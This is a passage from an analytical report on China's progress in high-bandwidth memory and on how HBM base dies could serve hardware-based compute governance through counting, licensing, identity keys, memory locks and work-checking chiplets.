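Huawei's 950PR accelerator went into mass production in early 2026. 东方财富网's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示自研HBM、逻辑堆叠等技术* (2026) describes its memory as HBM developed by Huawei, and TrendForce relayed a similar description. Epoch AI thinks the memory is probably closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones. In a picture said to show the accelerator, the memory modules sit too far from the compute dies for HBM. The bandwidth also fits Epoch AI's reading, since all of the 950PR's memory together is slower than one standard HBM4 stack. LPDDR needs no base die, so if Epoch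 AI is right, the 950PR isn't evidence either way about whether China can make one.

The 950DT is better evidence of Chinese HBM, but probably not of an HBM4 base die. Huawei lists 96-gigabyte and 144-gigabyte versions, both with 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Four stacks of about 1 terabyte per second each would fit both versions, with 8 core dies per stack in the smaller one and 12 in the larger, at 3 gigabytes per die. Six slower stacks with 2-gigabyte dies would fit too. Either way, each stack would be in the range of HBM3 or HBM3E, for which CXMT can make the base die itself. According to Mujtaba, JCET showed a package for HBM3E in 2026 that aims for 960 gigabytes per second per stack, close to what a four-stack 950DT would need.

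Epoch AI's median estimate is that in 2026 CXMT and XMC will supply enough HBM for about 240,000 of the 96-gigabyte 950DTs, and that smuggled HBM will be enough for another 80,000. Huawei appears to expect shortages to continue. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship, the 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK hynix memory because Chinese makers cannot produce enough.

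Huawei may also be trying to secure its own source of DRAM. *China's Memory Manufacturing Push*, from it-daily, describes reports that Huawei is building a DRAM plant in Shenzhen with the city government and the memory maker SwaySure. The reported plan is for 140,000 wafers a month. Nobody has independently confirmed it, and Huawei denies operating the wider network of chip factories that TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* links to the company. Even if the plant exists, it would supply core dies, and Huawei would still need a manufacturer for the base dies.

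A better sign of Huawei's progress is a paper it will present on 16 February 2027 at ISSCC, a leading chip-design conference. The title describes a custom HBM with 64 channels, 4,096 data pins, built-in memory controllers and five layers of bonded wafers. 李 (2026), in *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战*, notes that the conference accepts only designs that have been built and measured, so Huawei must have working silicon. Huawei has not disclosed the speed, how the layers are arranged or who makes any of them. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) says it is unclear how close the design is to commercial production, and 王 notes that its connection to the Ascend memory is unknown.

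HBM4 has 2,048 pins, so a stack with 4,096 would match the standard's bandwidth at only 4 gigabits per second per pin. A base die made on an older logic process could easily manage that speed. Chinese companies can't make the fastest transistors, so Huawei would avoid needing them by using denser connections, which Chinese companies can make. The controllers still need a logic process somewhere in the stack, but the title doesn't imply that it has to be an advanced one.

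In June, Wang and colleagues also expected Huawei and CXMT to develop custom HBM that does not follow JEDEC's interface and could therefore close the bandwidth gap. Huawei can adopt a custom interface more easily than a company that sells memory to many customers, because it controls the processor that the memory connects to.

### Stacking DRAM without standard HBM

CXMT is also working on memory that would not need an HBM base die. *China’s CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, July 2026) relayed a ZDNet Korea report that the company was turning towards custom stacked DRAM and 3D integrated circuits, which stack memory on top of logic. Signals travel only a very short vertical distance, so a designer can use many more connections and run each one slowly. The logic chip under the memory performs the functions of the base die, and in some designs it is the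 processor itself.

According to the report, Chinese companies have several sample chips and active projects with customers. The report gives no yields, and it is not known whether the memory can match HBM for running language models. Samsung and SK hynix are researching the same approach but have been cautious about selling it, because they earn most of their money from standard products. CXMT has less HBM business to protect, although making this memory would also take wafers away from its profitable ordinary DRAM.

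*China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that another Chinese company, DFSX, is developing stacked DRAM together with a design that combines several chips in one package. Stacked DRAM is more than a research idea, since several companies are developing it, but none of these projects is known to have reached volume production.

Stacking memory on the processor limits capacity. A layer of DRAM as dense as the core dies in Micron's HBM3E would hold about 17 gigabytes over the 800 square millimetres of an Ascend 950's compute dies. Four layers would hold 68 gigabytes, less than half of what the 950DT has beside its processor. The processor would also heat the memory above it, and hot DRAM needs more frequent refreshing. DRAM stacked on the processor therefore works better for small models, or as a fast store for part of the data, than as a general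 replacement for HBM.

China has unusually good experience with the bonding these designs need. YMTC, its largest maker of flash memory, has for years mass-produced chips using a method called Xtacking. It makes memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers, then joins them with hybrid bonding, which connects copper directly to copper without solder bumps. *YMTC and CXMT team up to accelerate Chinese domestic HBM production*, from Tom's Hardware, cites a DIGITIMES report that YMTC was exploring a partnership with CXMT to apply the method to HBM. Tom's Hardware reports that XMC, which YMTC controls, has its own project to package HBM with hybrid bonding and bought equipment for about 3,000 wafers a month.

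CXMT has also made progress here. At the same conference as Huawei, it will present a DDR5 chip that uses vertical transistors and wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonding and runs at 9.2 gigabits per second per pin.

Bonding whole wafers has a serious disadvantage for a company with low yields. A manufacturer that stacks individual dies can test them first and discard the bad ones, but one that bonds wafers can't avoid bonding good dies to bad ones. If 80% of the dies on each of five wafers worked, only 33% of the stacks would contain five good dies. At the 35% yield that Wang and colleagues model for CXMT's HBM core dies, fewer than 2% of stacks with four DRAM layers would have four good DRAM dies. Spare circuits can rescue some stacks, and dies that run at lower speeds should have higher yields, since fewer of them fail for being too slow. Even so, CXMT's core-die yield would matter more with wafer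 bonding than with stacking individual dies.

### Base die or core dies first

Zakaria expects CXMT to manage a less advanced HBM4 with a 12-nanometre base die, though he comes closest to saying that the base die will prevent China from making HBM4. He argues that the base die caps bandwidth however good the memory above it is, and that without advanced logic CXMT will struggle to make competitive HBM4 and HBM4E.

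The opposing view is that core dies and stacking will hold CXMT back first. Wang and colleagues see stacking as the main obstacle to CXMT's HBM production, and core-die yield as another major one. Epoch AI finds that HBM supply limits the number of Huawei accelerators through 2026 and 2027, which is compatible with this view.

The evidence favours the second view. SK hynix's 12-nanometre base die removes the strongest reason to think that HBM4 requires a more advanced node. But CXMT is behind on core dies. SK hynix and Micron make their HBM4 core dies on the 1b generation and Samsung uses 1c, while CXMT is still moving from the equivalent of 1z to that of 1a. CXMT can make its own base dies for HBM3E, yet its HBM3E yield is reportedly only 20% to 30%. Even a perfect base die from SMIC would not fix these problems, and a poor one could slow every stack but would not by itself make HBM4 scarce.

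Zakaria's argument seems stronger for HBM4E, but the core dies are again the harder problem. A standard HBM4E stack can probably reuse a 12-nanometre base die. The established makers will build the core dies on their 1c or 1γ processes, and Zakaria expects that generation to be extremely difficult to make without EUV. Micron uses EUV for only one layer of its 1γ process, so CXMT might replace EUV there with extra patterning steps. Those steps would add cost and reduce yield, which is already CXMT's weak point.

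The base die could still hold up HBM4 if nobody in China has started on it. If CXMT's core dies improved quickly enough to be ready for HBM4 in 2028, a base-die project that began only then would delay the product by a year or two, even though SMIC had been capable of the process all along. CXMT and Huawei have good reason to avoid this delay, and Huawei, at least, is already combining memory with logic, as its ISSCC design shows.

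Huawei's roadmap gives a rough idea of the timing. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 970 at the end of 2028 with 14.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and Epoch AI infers that Huawei expects Chinese memory to be between HBM3E and HBM4 by then. If the chip uses eight stacks, each would have to deliver 1.8 terabytes per second, or 88% of the HBM4 standard. A 2,048-bit base die could reach that at about 7 gigabits per second per pin, well below the speed SK hynix gets from a 12-nanometre base die. Huawei would still need millions of working stacks to sell the accelerator in large numbers.

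## Base dies in hardware-based compute governance

US export controls restrict chips to slow one country's AI industry. Compute governance is the broader idea of governments overseeing AI development through the computing power, or compute, that it needs. They might do this to enforce safety rules on domestic companies or to check that a rival is keeping a treaty.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the case on which many later proposals build. Unlike the data and algorithms that AI also needs, chips are physical objects that people can't copy and send anywhere. A large AI project is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, and regulators can measure how much computing power a developer has. A few companies control key steps in making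 the chips, so there are few factories to watch. The paper argues that governments could use these properties to see who is building advanced AI, influence who gets chips and enforce rules. It suggests, among other measures, an international registry of AI chips.

A foundry-made base die is easy to count, comes from a small number of factories and has almost no use outside HBM. Governments could count base dies, require licences to sell them, or have security functions built into them. There appears to be no published proposal to count or license base dies specifically, so the analysis of those two uses is inferred from proposals about AI chips and HBM. Researchers have proposed security functions in or beneath HBM, but only in outline.

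### Proposals and laws in 2025 and 2026

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require companies to verify that advanced AI chips sold abroad have not been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, from the Office of Senator Banks, reported that the Senate's annual defence bill would probably include it, along with two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. Congress was still negotiating in mid-November and expected to release the final text in December.

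The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the department could choose on-site audits instead of a mechanism in the chip, and that the audits only have to be "periodic". An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version also orders a study of tamper prevention and workload verification (checking what a chip is being used for). The department could then require further mechanisms within two years of the study. Base-die functions would be more relevant to that second stage than to the first, which mainly concerns location.

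The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

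Proposals for international agreements go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators provide would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The treaty's web version, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, lists HBM among the components made by so few companies that monitoring production would be feasible. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) makes the same argument and mentions the three HBM makers.

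*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering work but no basic research. The table matches uses of the base die to the most similar mechanisms in the survey. The ratings are for those mechanisms in general, and a version in the base die could be harder to build.

| Use of the base die | Closest mechanism | Ansari's rating |
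|---|---|---|
| Counting dies and stacks | Chip registry | Near-term |
| Licensing sales | Export controls | Already deployable |
| Proving an accelerator's location | Timing replies to a signal | Near-term in software |
| Locking the memory | Off-switch in the chip | Needs research |
| Checking the processor's work | Separate processor that monitors it | Needs research |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least developed. The same is true of mechanisms that rely on base dies. Counting the dies could start with records that companies already keep, but it would not show how anyone uses the accelerators.

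### Counting base dies

Each HBM stack has one base die, so the number of good base dies limits the number of stacks, which in turn limits the number of accelerators:

maximum number of accelerators = good base dies × stacking yield ÷ stacks per accelerator

In the earlier calculation for SK hynix, 9.03 million good base dies were enough for one million accelerators with eight stacks each, or two million with four. A regulator therefore has to know how many stacks each accelerator design uses to turn a count of base dies into a count of accelerators.

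Counting processors at TSMC would be less reliable than counting base dies, because processors are easier to disguise, as the Sophgo case suggests. Total output of advanced logic chips is also a poor measure of AI chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, but about 12% of its advanced logic dies.

Counting processor capacity without counting HBM stacks would have greatly overstated how many accelerators Huawei could build. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But the 13 million HBM stacks that China had reportedly stockpiled were enough for only about 1.6 million Ascend 910C accelerators.

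The stockpile also shows why timely records matter. The Decoder, citing SemiAnalysis, reported that Samsung shipped 7 million of those stacks in the month between the announcement of the US restrictions and their start, enough for 875,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. Monthly shipment reports would have revealed the rush, though perhaps too late to stop it.

Inspectors could count finished stacks at the three memory makers without counting base dies. Counting both would give them a second record, from a different company in a different country, to compare with SK hynix's figures. The second record would be less independent for Samsung's HBM4, because Samsung makes both the base dies and the stacks.

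Comparing base die deliveries with finished stacks works only if inspectors know the stacking yield. Suppose TSMC delivers 10 million good base dies and SK hynix reports 8 million finished stacks. If 88.6% of stacks work, SK hynix should have 8.86 million, and the missing 860,000 would be enough for about 107,000 accelerators. But SK hynix could explain the whole gap by reporting a yield of 80%. Inspectors would also need to count the failed stacks and check that those recorded as scrap were destroyed.

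Outsiders cannot make this comparison today. Epoch AI estimates HBM use by multiplying estimated accelerator sales by the memory in each accelerator, so any error in the sales figures carries over to the HBM figures. Actual counts of base dies could expose such an error. Publishing detailed counts would reveal SK hynix's production to its competitors, but regulators could keep company figures confidential and publish only totals.

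Coverage is a bigger problem, because foundry records would miss HBM3E, Micron's HBM4 and accelerators that use no HBM. Even a good count would be too coarse to enforce a limit like the 16 accelerators Scher and colleagues would allow, since a 1% error in 8 million stacks is enough memory for 10,000 accelerators. Counting could show that production roughly matches what companies declare, but finding small hidden clusters would take other methods.

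### Licensing base dies

A rule that named base dies as controlled parts would close two gaps in US law. TSMC may currently be able to sell CXMT a base die without a licence if the die comes from an approved designer or is made on an older, planar process.

The rule could reuse the existing limit of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, applied to the fastest speed the die is designed for. A base die with HBM3's 1,024 pins, running at 6.4 gigabits per second per pin, and an area of 140.8 square millimetres would have a bandwidth density of 5.8. The limit would therefore cover even a fairly slow base die on a 28-nanometre process. If the rule used the seller's stated speed instead, a foundry's customer could label a fast die as a slow one.

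The rule would have little immediate effect on China, because base dies are not what is holding CXMT back. It would mostly prevent a foreign foundry from helping CXMT reach HBM4 sooner if CXMT later develops good core dies.

Licensing could also help the government count base dies. A foundry that needs permission to sell them has to find out who will stack memory on them, and the government can require it to report how many it ships. For sales from TSMC to SK hynix, a general exception with regular reports would be enough. Requiring individual licences for these orders would delay HBM production without keeping base dies from any buyer the United States distrusts.

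Governments could also adopt such a rule together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes shared export controls on AI chips and their major components, under which an international authority would in effect issue the licences. Base dies could be among those components. According to the paper, such an agreement is hard to protect against a member that later decides to break it. If the agreement covered base dies, a country with its own foundry could leave and keep producing them, while a country that only buys HBM could not.

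### An identity and a lock

A serial number that anyone can read is easy to copy. To give a base die a reliable identity, its maker would store a secret key in it and put the matching public key in a registry. A verifier would send the die a random number, and the die would sign it with the secret key. The verifier could check the signature with the public key but could not work out the secret key from it. Because the number is new each time, an old reply could not be reused.

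The time the reply takes also limits how far away the die can be. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers for this purpose would cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has secure circuits that could do the signing, so locating Nvidia's accelerators does not require a base die. A base die would be more useful in accelerators whose processors lack such circuits.

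An identity key in each base die would help investigators trace smuggled memory. When TechInsights took apart Huawei's accelerators, it could tell which companies had made the HBM. With the key, investigators might also learn which customer had bought the stack. But the key wouldn't prevent anyone from using smuggled memory in a data centre that never responds to verification requests.

Some smugglers reportedly get around the US rule by removing HBM stacks from cheap processors. A lock between the base die and the processor could make the removed memory unusable with any other chip. The two would exchange keys at the packaging plant. Each time the accelerator started up, the base die would send the processor a random number and release data only if the reply was correct. This would close the loophole without a new legal limit on how much memory a weak processor may have.

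Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, designed a security block that checks a signed licence before it lets part of a chip operate. Ansari puts its size at about 40,000 transistors, less than 0.001% of the 4.2 to 4.9 billion that would fit on a 12-nanometre base die. Petrie wants thousands of blocks on each accelerator so that an attacker cannot disable them one at a time. Ten thousand would take up 8% to 10% of the base die's transistors, compared with about 0.5% of an H100's. A standard base die has unused space, so even that many might fit.

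The Chip Security Act would probably not require such a lock. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a clause under which the bill does not require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch. A base die that only proves its identity would satisfy that clause, but one that withholds data from the wrong processor might not, even though it would never interfere with an unaltered accelerator.

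### Checking the processor's work

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor", a small separate chip or circuit that monitors an accelerator and confirms that its owner is following agreed rules. It could certify, for example, that a training run stayed below a limit, without revealing the model. The paper considers several places for this processor and calls future HBM with built-in processors promising. All leading accelerators need HBM, which holds the model's weights and much of the intermediate data and varies less across accelerators than most other parts.

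Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* develops this into the proposal closest to a governance function in the base die. An open-source chiplet beneath the HBM stacks would monitor data going to and from the memory. It could record snapshots of the memory or repeat a random sample of the processor's calculations to check the results. The design would not require trusting the processor, and the chiplet's position under the stacks would make it hard to tamper with. The proposal appears in a workshop paper whose abstract describes no prototype.

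Random checks can work well even if the chiplet repeats only a few calculations. If it checks a fraction p of them and the owner falsifies k, the chance of catching at least one is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the chiplet checks one calculation in a thousand, an owner who falsifies 1,000 has a 63% chance of being caught, and one who falsifies 5,000 has a 99.3% chance. A prohibited training run would involve far more than that. The chiplet needs a secure source of random numbers so that the owner can't predict which calculations it will check.

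However, a base die can access only some of the data in a calculation. The processor keeps some intermediate results in its own caches and never sends them to HBM. An accelerator with eight stacks may also spread one calculation's data across all of them, so the base dies would have to exchange data, or one guarantee processor would have to collect it from all eight. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a guarantee processor should be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units in Nvidia's Blackwell GPU. Even this small part of the GPU's work would be demanding for a base die, which until recently did little more than pass signals along.

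NVHBM removes one obstacle to using the base die for compute governance, because its base die contains the memory controller. Every read and write to the stack goes through that controller, so it could record or refuse requests. The private link is also a crude barrier to reuse, but it offers no cryptographic protection. Other companies that license the interface could presumably use a diverted stack, and Nvidia did not mention keys, signatures or checks on the processor's work in its announcement.

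The closed design also makes NVHBM a poor basis for oversight. Petrie's chiplet is open-source so that people who distrust its maker can inspect it, and it would work with several companies' accelerators through the HBM standard. Only Nvidia controls the design of NVHBM's base die. If Nvidia added monitoring to it, Nvidia would be overseeing its own GPUs. Amazon's accelerators would contain a competitor's circuit that monitors Amazon's workloads, which Amazon would be unlikely to accept without an independent audit.

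None of these functions could have much effect soon. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to leading accelerators would take one to four years, and that those accelerators would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in advanced AI development. A project that began now would therefore reach that point between 2030 and 2034. HBM5, expected around 2028, is probably the first generation whose base die could still change substantially.

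### Memory made in China

China could avoid foreign controls on base dies by combining SMIC's base dies with CXMT's core dies and Huawei's processors. Licensing and built-in functions would then have no effect unless China adopted them too. Counting could still work under a treaty that gave inspectors access to Chinese factories. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that factories capable of making the most advanced AI chips are currently too large and complex to keep secret, so inspectors could concentrate on the known ones.

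Other governments would learn more from China's finished HBM stacks than from its base dies, because good core dies are the scarcer part there. Without a treaty, they would have to rely on intelligence and teardowns, as they do now.

Stricter controls also encourage companies to find substitutes. Sastry and colleagues list this among the risks of compute governance, along with smuggling and evasion. For China the extra incentive would be small, because the existing ban on HBM already pushes CXMT and Huawei to develop their own. The effect could be larger elsewhere. If a rule covered only base dies made by foundries, a memory maker could avoid it by making the die in-house, as Micron does for HBM4. A rule covering all base dies above a certain bandwidth density would prevent that, but designers could still use memory without a base die, such as DRAM stacked directly on the processor. Governments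 would have to extend the rule whenever a new kind of fast memory came into wide use.

### Trust in built-in functions

Nvidia says publicly, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the Chip Security Act requires none of these. That reply is good for location checks but weaker for a base die that monitors memory traffic or locks the memory. Such a die would have access to the model's weights, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and a flaw in the die could expose them.

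Governments would also worry about sabotage. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state involved in the design could hide a function that shuts accelerators down on a signal or introduces subtle errors into their calculations. They suggest publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to run the same check on processors from different manufacturers and accept the majority result.

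Inspectors could scan base dies fairly easily before stacking, but afterwards a dozen core dies cover them. To be sure that nobody swapped the dies, inspectors would need a secure record of each batch from the foundry to the memory plant. Using several manufacturers is harder, because all NVHBM base dies may come from TSMC. A buyer in China would have as little reason to trust a TSMC die as a buyer in the United States would have to trust one from SMIC. Monitoring functions are therefore more realistic, at least at first, as a domestic requirement than as part of a treaty between rivals.

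If a lock let a government withhold permission to use the memory after a sale, that government could disable another country's data centres. Ansari considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones. The lock described above would avoid it, because the two chips would need no further permission once the packaging plant had paired them.

### Oversight and a crisis in Taiwan

Concentrated production is easier to oversee but more vulnerable to disruption. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that governments could halt production of new AI chips in an emergency because there are so few chip factories, packaging plants and HBM makers. A war or an earthquake could halt production for the same reason. *High Bandwidth Memory* (Freed, Pilz and colleagues, 2026) describes HBM production as already concentrated in a handful of facilities in East Asia. Moving SK hynix's base dies to TSMC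 gave inspectors another supplier to check, but it also exposed another stage of production to a crisis in Taiwan.

The conflict between oversight and resilient supply is limited, because oversight needs a small number of cooperative producers with good records, which can be in different places. If three sites each made a third of the base dies, inspectors would have about three times as many sites to visit, but losing one site would stop only a third of production. The extra inspectors would cost very little compared with the accelerators that could not be finished if a single site failed. Base-die production also takes few wafers, so spreading it across several countries would be cheaper than spreading processor production.

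Spreading base die production across several countries would slow enforcement. A single government can stop deliveries from one site, but if there were sites in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, three governments would have to agree, and any of them could still allow sales to a customer that the others had cut off. US law would reach all three sites through the foreign direct product rule, but a treaty that depended on that rule would give the United States more power than other members might accept. The need for agreement would, however, make it harder for one government to use the controls in an unrelated trade dispute.

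Better oversight would not justify keeping base die production in Taiwan. Most accelerators already need a processor or packaging from Taiwan, so inspectors could count them there. Making base dies in other countries would mainly protect the supply of accelerators built outside Taiwan, which are also the ones that inspectors in Taiwan would miss if they could not count base dies. If SK hynix adds Intel as a second foundry for HBM4E, governments could ask both foundries to keep the same records from the start, so that no base dies go uncounted.
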